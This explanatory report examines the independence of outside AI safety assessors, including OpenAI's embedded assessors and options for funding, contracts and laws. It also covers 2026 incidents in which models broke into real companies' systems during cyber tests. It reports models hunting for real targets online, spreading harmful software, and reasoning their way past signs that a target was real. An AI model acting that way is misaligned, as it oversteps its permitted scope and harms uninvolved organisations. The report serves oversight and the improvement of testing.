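Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened. METR is one of the four assessors OpenAI announced in November, although its work is narrower in scope than METR had proposed.

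### What OpenAI's embedded assessors can see

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, which included giving OpenAI time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI announced the first four agreements on November 16.

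| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the access it has agreed; a broader test of monitoring is still under discussion |
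| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no payment; no publication of results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the pilot's terms. Transluce, a non-profit, is taking no money from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and office space. But OpenAI still approves the Transluce staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. So a tester that refuses payment can still face most of the pressures it would face if the client paid.

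Transluce has some protection in return. Apart from those restrictions, it has the final say over its report, and it will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit will receive the full version and can hear complaints. Kolter's possible conflict has some practical importance here, because he chairs that committee and may work for another outside tester.

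Apollo Research's terms are also better than ones that simply give OpenAI a right of approval. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has less freedom to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That won't reassure an employee who wants to keep something from a manager. Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently.

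Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the same outlet that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which could reveal concerns that never reach a formal report. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that OpenAI wouldn't decide so much of what the assessors see in an independent investigation. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It has agreed on plans with Transluce for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

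OpenAI has some good reasons to place limits on assessors. Its models and code are valuable, and an assessor who also works with a competitor could leak secrets by accident. But these reasons don't explain why assessors should need permission to talk to a researcher about a safety test. The agreements are better than a few days with an unreleased model, but they fall well short of what Altman promised.

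### Who else could pay

A different payer can remove some of these conflicts, but each arrangement leaves someone with an interest in the result.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-pays | Developer | Developer | The tester wants another contract |
| Unpaid assessment | Donors, with some costs covered by the developer | Developer | The developer limits access |
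| Pooled fund with random assignment | All developers | The fund | Developers influence the fund, or too few testers qualify |
| Government contract with a company | Taxpayers | Government | The company tries to please the government instead |
| Government testing | Taxpayers | Government | Developers refuse access, or political priorities change |

A pooled fund comes closest to the Gujarat experiment. Suppose frontier developers had to provide $50 million a year between them, in proportion to their computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest developers, OpenAI would pay about $14 million and SpaceXAI about $5 million. At $500,000 per test, the fund could buy 100 tests a year. A developer that disliked a result would still have to pay and couldn't replace the tester. The developers shouldn't control the fund's board, because they could then jointly choose lenient testers.

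The Alignment Project shows that companies and governments will put money into a shared fund for safety. The UK's AI Security Institute launched it in 2025 with about £15 million, and its backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The project gives grants for alignment research but doesn't assign testers to models. A startup can use a grant to develop a method that no developer would buy, but it would still need a developer's permission to try that method on an unreleased model.

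A government can also hire companies to test models. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help its AI Office assess the risks of general-purpose models. This gives testing firms a customer that doesn't sell models, and a firm could then refuse work from developers. However, a government may want the risks exaggerated if it favours new rules, or played down if it wants a domestic developer to succeed.

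Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI do not need to make sales as private firms do, and some can draw on classified knowledge. They still mostly depend on developers for access. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity set up testing by the National Security Agency, but the testing is voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

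Publication rights would cost very little and could improve any of these arrangements. A contract could let the tester publish without the developer's approval after a fixed period, such as 60 days, and a neutral person could settle disputes over redactions. The contract should also let the tester say that a test took place, even if the developer ends it early, because otherwise the public would hear only about tests that went well.

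The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testers, has published AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work. Transluce will use it to describe its conditions at OpenAI. If other testers do the same, readers can compare how much access developers allow and give less weight to results from developers that allow less.

### What laws and pledges require

Laws could give testers the power they lack as suppliers, but recent ones mostly leave the developer in charge. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows penalties for breaking it, which may encourage them to promise less. OpenAI has long had a Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, which includes working with outside evaluators. In May 2026 it published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private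 Gain points out that the new document says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders.

Illinois' SB 315 will require compliance audits from 2028. This will create steady demand for auditors, but the developer will still be the customer. Gujarat also required audits by law and limited how long an auditor could work for the same client, yet almost a third of the audits under its old system were false. An Illinois regulator could make the audits more trustworthy by assigning the auditors itself or repeating a random sample of their work.

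SB 813, a California bill from 2025, resembles a proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Under that proposal, the government authorises private organisations to certify developers. Developers can choose whether to take part, and those that meet the certifier's standard get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse their models.

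Ball thinks private certifiers could adapt faster than a central regulator, and he wants several of them to compete so that better approaches can emerge. Competition could also reward the most lenient certifier, particularly when a certificate would help a developer a great deal in court. Ball recognises this risk and proposes government oversight to prevent it. That oversight would need to include something like Gujarat's surprise checks, since a regulator that only reads the certifiers' reports won't know which are too lenient.

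The 2025 text of AB 1405 required AI auditors to register with the state, gave the public a way to report misconduct, and barred auditors from taking a job with a company within a year of auditing it. The last rule would reduce an important conflict of interest in AI, where a tester's employees may hope to work for a frontier developer. The bill still let developers choose and pay their auditors, so it would have made auditors more accountable but not fully independent.

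In an October 2026 letter to California's governor, OpenAI backed annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. This suggests that California did not yet require them. Support from a large developer makes such a law more likely, but how independent the audits are will depend on the law's details. A developer may be happy with a yearly audit if it can choose the auditor and limit what the auditor sees.

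The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, but OpenAI chose the assessors and negotiated their access. The accord has brought assessors some work, but it is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

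The embedded-evaluator pledges have the same weakness, though reporters and former employees can compare what a company promised with what it does, as they did within days in OpenAI's case.

Courts can order a developer to hand over evidence that its safety suppliers have no power to demand. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI calls the suit unfair. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages and test records, including material that its embedded assessors can't see.

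## The 2026 failures in Irregular's tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each reported that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that Irregular ran. California's lawsuit cites a different break-in, which began during one of OpenAI's own tests.

### Irregular and its customers

Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher, founded Irregular in 2023 and is its chief executive. The company works from Tel Aviv and has about 45 employees, according to a New York Times profile republished in The Indian Express. It has raised about $80 million from Sequoia Capital, Redpoint Ventures and other investors, who valued it at $450 million in 2025, according to a CNBC report carried by the Chinese site iFeng.

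The four developers usually have Irregular test their models' hacking ability before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied models without some of the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Irregular's August 2026 postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes a typical job as thousands of simulated attacks by at least two models, completed in about 48 to 72 hours.

### Exercises that reached real companies

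The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and OpenAI say their models' instructions ruled out any internet access. But the test machines were connected to the internet, and in a small share of runs the models looked for their target there.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detail. Irregular had given one fictional company a name that matched a real web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used what it took from that system to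 get further into the company's systems.

The third incident involved an unreleased research model. It couldn't reach its target either, so it searched online for other targets and broke into an unrelated company. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The New York Times profile says the model in one of Anthropic's cases chose not to attack, which doesn't match Anthropic's own report.

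OpenAI (2026) describes a model that broke into a real website with the same name as its fictional target. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems. Meta says only that its case resembled the others.

### Who knew, and who told the public

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system |
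| April | The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's first report |
| May | Gemini gets into three companies' systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face during a separate test |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic starts searching its old test records, stops its cyber tests and finds three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
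| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic tells the public |
| August 4 | OpenAI tells the public |
| Early August | Meta confirms that one of its models broke into another organisation |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its postmortem |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| September 18 | Bloomberg reports Google's confirmation |

Anthropic found the January incident in August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR and came across a batch that its first search had missed. Anthropic says it then ran an automated search of about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

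Constantin reports that Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July. That fits OpenAI's account, and Meta also says it heard from Irregular. But Anthropic says it alerted Irregular, and it had started looking only because of OpenAI's news about the Hugging Face attack. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report hadn't noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Without the Hugging Face attack, the problem might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

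Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined on August 7 to say whether other customers were affected. If Irregular had told all four developers in late July, it already knew that Google was affected. It may have owed Google confidentiality, but it also wrote in its postmortem that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", and Google's confirmation came about five weeks after that.

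### How many incidents there were

Anthropic's count rose from three incidents in six runs to four in seven. OpenAI reports one affected website, Meta one organisation and Google three companies' systems. These figures add up to at least nine affected organisations, but some were probably counted more than once, because Irregular says models from a few of its customers targeted the same real web address.

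Irregular doesn't give the total number of incidents. It says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it doesn't say how many simulations it ran, so the total can't be calculated from that rate.

It says that every disclosure concerns the "same underlying issue", that this issue came from a single test scenario, and that the cases are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic, however, says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Both companies could be right that one kind of mistake left the machines online, but the break-ins would still be separate events.

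Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made much the same objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He thought Irregular was using wordplay to hide the deeper problem. He also complained that the postmortem didn't attach dates or people's names to the promised fixes, so outsiders couldn't check any of it. Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, called the postmortem "full of excuses".

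Some of the criticism is weaker. Woodward notes that Irregular gives three reasons for the clash of names: its staff missed the real address, the address was obscure, and new addresses can appear after a test is designed. He argues that checking names again before each run, as Irregular proposes, directly fixes only the last. But a second check could also catch a name that staff missed the first time. The Record adds that Irregular didn't say whether anyone had notified the affected organisations, but Irregular states in the postmortem that it made sure they were notified.

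### The supplier's mistake

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, while OpenAI called it a misconfiguration. At a conference in London on November 3, Lahav said that an error had led to a misunderstanding and that nobody had set up the isolation as intended. He blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

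The choice of word affects who should pay for the damage. If Irregular agreed to close the environment and forgot, the fault is mostly its own. If each company thought the other had settled whether to close it, they share the fault. Irregular now promises to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers, which suggests that the earlier arrangements were vague. The contracts that would show what the companies agreed aren't public.

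Irregular should have noticed the open connection, because in an environment that should be closed, any traffic to an outside address is a warning, whatever the model is doing. It has a better excuse for missing particular attacks, since the records of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make, and the real ones usually came late, after hundreds of steps. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before it offered to test anyone's models.

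Lahav also said the fix was simple and took place the same day "where everything happened". He must mean the day the companies understood the problem, since the first known break-in was six months earlier.

Britain's AISI also had failures that summer, so this weakness isn't limited to small companies. In a test that began on July 25, models to which AISI had deliberately given internet access took 19 unauthorised actions, including two by an OpenAI model. But AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. It also published the number of actions, the models' names and when it detected the activity. Publishing these details was probably easier because AISI had no paying customers to consult first.

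### The developer's duty to check

A developer that gives an outside firm a model without its usual safeguards can't leave all the precautions to that firm. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access without checking whether this was true, and didn't tell Claude which systems were off limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but generally it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

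Sampling is a bad way to find something this rare. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, of which six were bad. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs would have about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six (1 − 0.99^6). Reading 10% would raise the chance to 47%. Anthropic doesn't say how large its samples were.

Anthropic found its own incidents and wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. OpenAI and Meta learned from Irregular what their models had done. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), critics blame many of the year's incidents on security lapses at the AI companies.

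### The model's own conduct

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than misalignment, because the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Lahav likewise said the models had done what the tests required. Irregular wrote that the case of the matching name showed nothing notable about any particular model.

In September, Anthropic said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. After a closer look, it found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm.

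To study Mythos 5, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't much change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the same situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that its setup may not predict behaviour in the real world.

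Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. The model went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that stopped may have done so by chance, since it carried on in most of Anthropic's re-runs.

These findings come from the developer, but they are more believable than its first account because they make its product look worse. They also weaken Irregular's claim, at least for Opus 4.7, which attacked the company with the matching name.

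Anthropic believes a closed network would have prevented all of its incidents, so the supplier's mistake matters most as a cause. With better checks, the developer could have noticed the open connection or stopped the attacks sooner. A better-behaved model would have stopped by itself, and this is the only one of the three protections that still works when the supplier and the developer both make mistakes.

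### Four developers and one tester

Sequoia presented Irregular's position inside several frontier developers as a strength that gave it "unprecedented access". That position also meant that a mistake by Irregular could affect all of those developers.

Suppose four developers each hire a different testing firm, and each firm has an independent 10% chance of a serious failure this year. Now suppose all four hire the same firm, which also has a 10% chance of failing, and its failure affects every customer.

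| Arrangement | Expected number of developers affected | Chance that at least one is affected | Chance that all four are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers, four testers | 0.4 | 34.4% | 0.01% |
| Four developers, two testers with two customers each | 0.4 | 19% | 1% |
| Four developers, one tester | 0.4 | 10% | 10% |

The expected number is the same in every row. Sharing one tester raises the chance of a year without any failure from about 66% to 90%, but it also makes a failure that hits all four developers a thousand times as likely.

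A failure that affects all four developers at once is worse than four failures spread over several years. If the shared firm has to stop work, every developer loses its tester at the same time, perhaps just before a release. If the firm's method makes models look less dangerous than they are, all four developers will underestimate the danger, and comparing their results won't reveal the mistake. A developer may not know that it shares the risk, because testers keep their work for other customers confidential.

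A shared tester also has advantages. When one customer reports a problem, it can warn the others, as Irregular did when it told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. It might also spend its larger income on better controls. If that halved its chance of failure to 5%, the expected number of affected developers would fall to 0.2. But the chance that all four are affected would still be 500 times as high as with separate testers.

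The real case was more complicated than the example because the same open connection did more damage at some developers than at others. Separate testers also may not be fully independent if they copy the same test or use the same software.

As a precaution, each developer could give part of the work to a second firm, but qualified firms may be hard to find. Sundeep Bhimireddy, who leads the startup Von AI, told CNBC that few organisations have the skills for the most advanced security tests. Besides Irregular, he mentioned METR and Apollo Research.

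### Contracts and new rules for tests

Irregular seems to have kept its customers. OpenAI said in August that it would continue the partnership, Anthropic said it looked forward to more joint work, and Lahav told The New York Times that Irregular was still working with AI companies. No developer has publicly ended its contract. Any refunds, damages or new terms are private, as is Irregular's revenue before and after the incidents.

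As far as outsiders can tell, Irregular has lost none of these four customers over a very public failure. This weakens the argument that fear for its reputation keeps a tester careful. The developers may have decided that an honest mistake deserved a second chance, or they may have had no suitable alternative.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. By August 31 it had resumed them and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new practices. It hasn't said whether Irregular is among the testers that resumed.

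Under the new practices, a test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. The tester also has the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, before the real test. Software watches each run and ends it if the model goes outside the permitted scope. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester will first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop this behaviour.

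Testers must also confirm that the exercise has a solution. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, the model turned to real companies after it had trouble reaching the fictional one. Testers should also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. If someone leaves the connection open, the instruction still applies, but a model that was told it has no access has a reason to treat whatever it finds online as fake.

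All this takes time, and Irregular's customers usually want their results in two or three days. Unless developers allow more time or pay for more staff, the time pressure that Lahav blamed will get worse.

Irregular and AISI both argue that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a closed test may understate what a model can do. That justifies designing such tests carefully, but it doesn't excuse an open connection in a test that should have been closed. Irregular promised a white paper on how to run these tests safely, and OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing. Neither the white paper nor the review's results appear to be public.

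### Disclosure and liability

Trevor Koverko, a co-founder of the data company Sapien, told CNBC that developers have no legal duty to disclose test results, but have an interest in releasing some before lawmakers and regulators step in. Koverko isn't a regulator, and other laws, such as data breach laws, might still apply to a particular break-in. The incidents led to no known new disclosure rule for testers. Each developer chose when to disclose, and Irregular held back its account out of respect for its customers' disclosure processes.

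A contract could prevent some of this delay by requiring the tester to warn affected organisations immediately and allowing it to publish the number of incidents after, say, 30 days, without naming the customers. Under such terms, Irregular could have published a total in early September even if Google had wanted to stay anonymous.

Liability is still unsettled. According to The Record, the break-ins could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. Criminal hacking laws usually require proof that a person knowingly gained access, which would be hard to establish against staff who thought the target was fictional. An affected company might have a better chance suing for negligence, and the developer and Irregular could then dispute which of them should pay. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta didn't answer Martin's questions about whether the police had contacted them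 or whether any affected organisation was considering legal action.

The Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection agency, has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. It isn't public whether the investigation covers Irregular's tests.

METR is investigating Anthropic's four incidents under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the report METR published on Anthropic on November 5 is about how AI speeds up the company's research. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on the break-ins yet.
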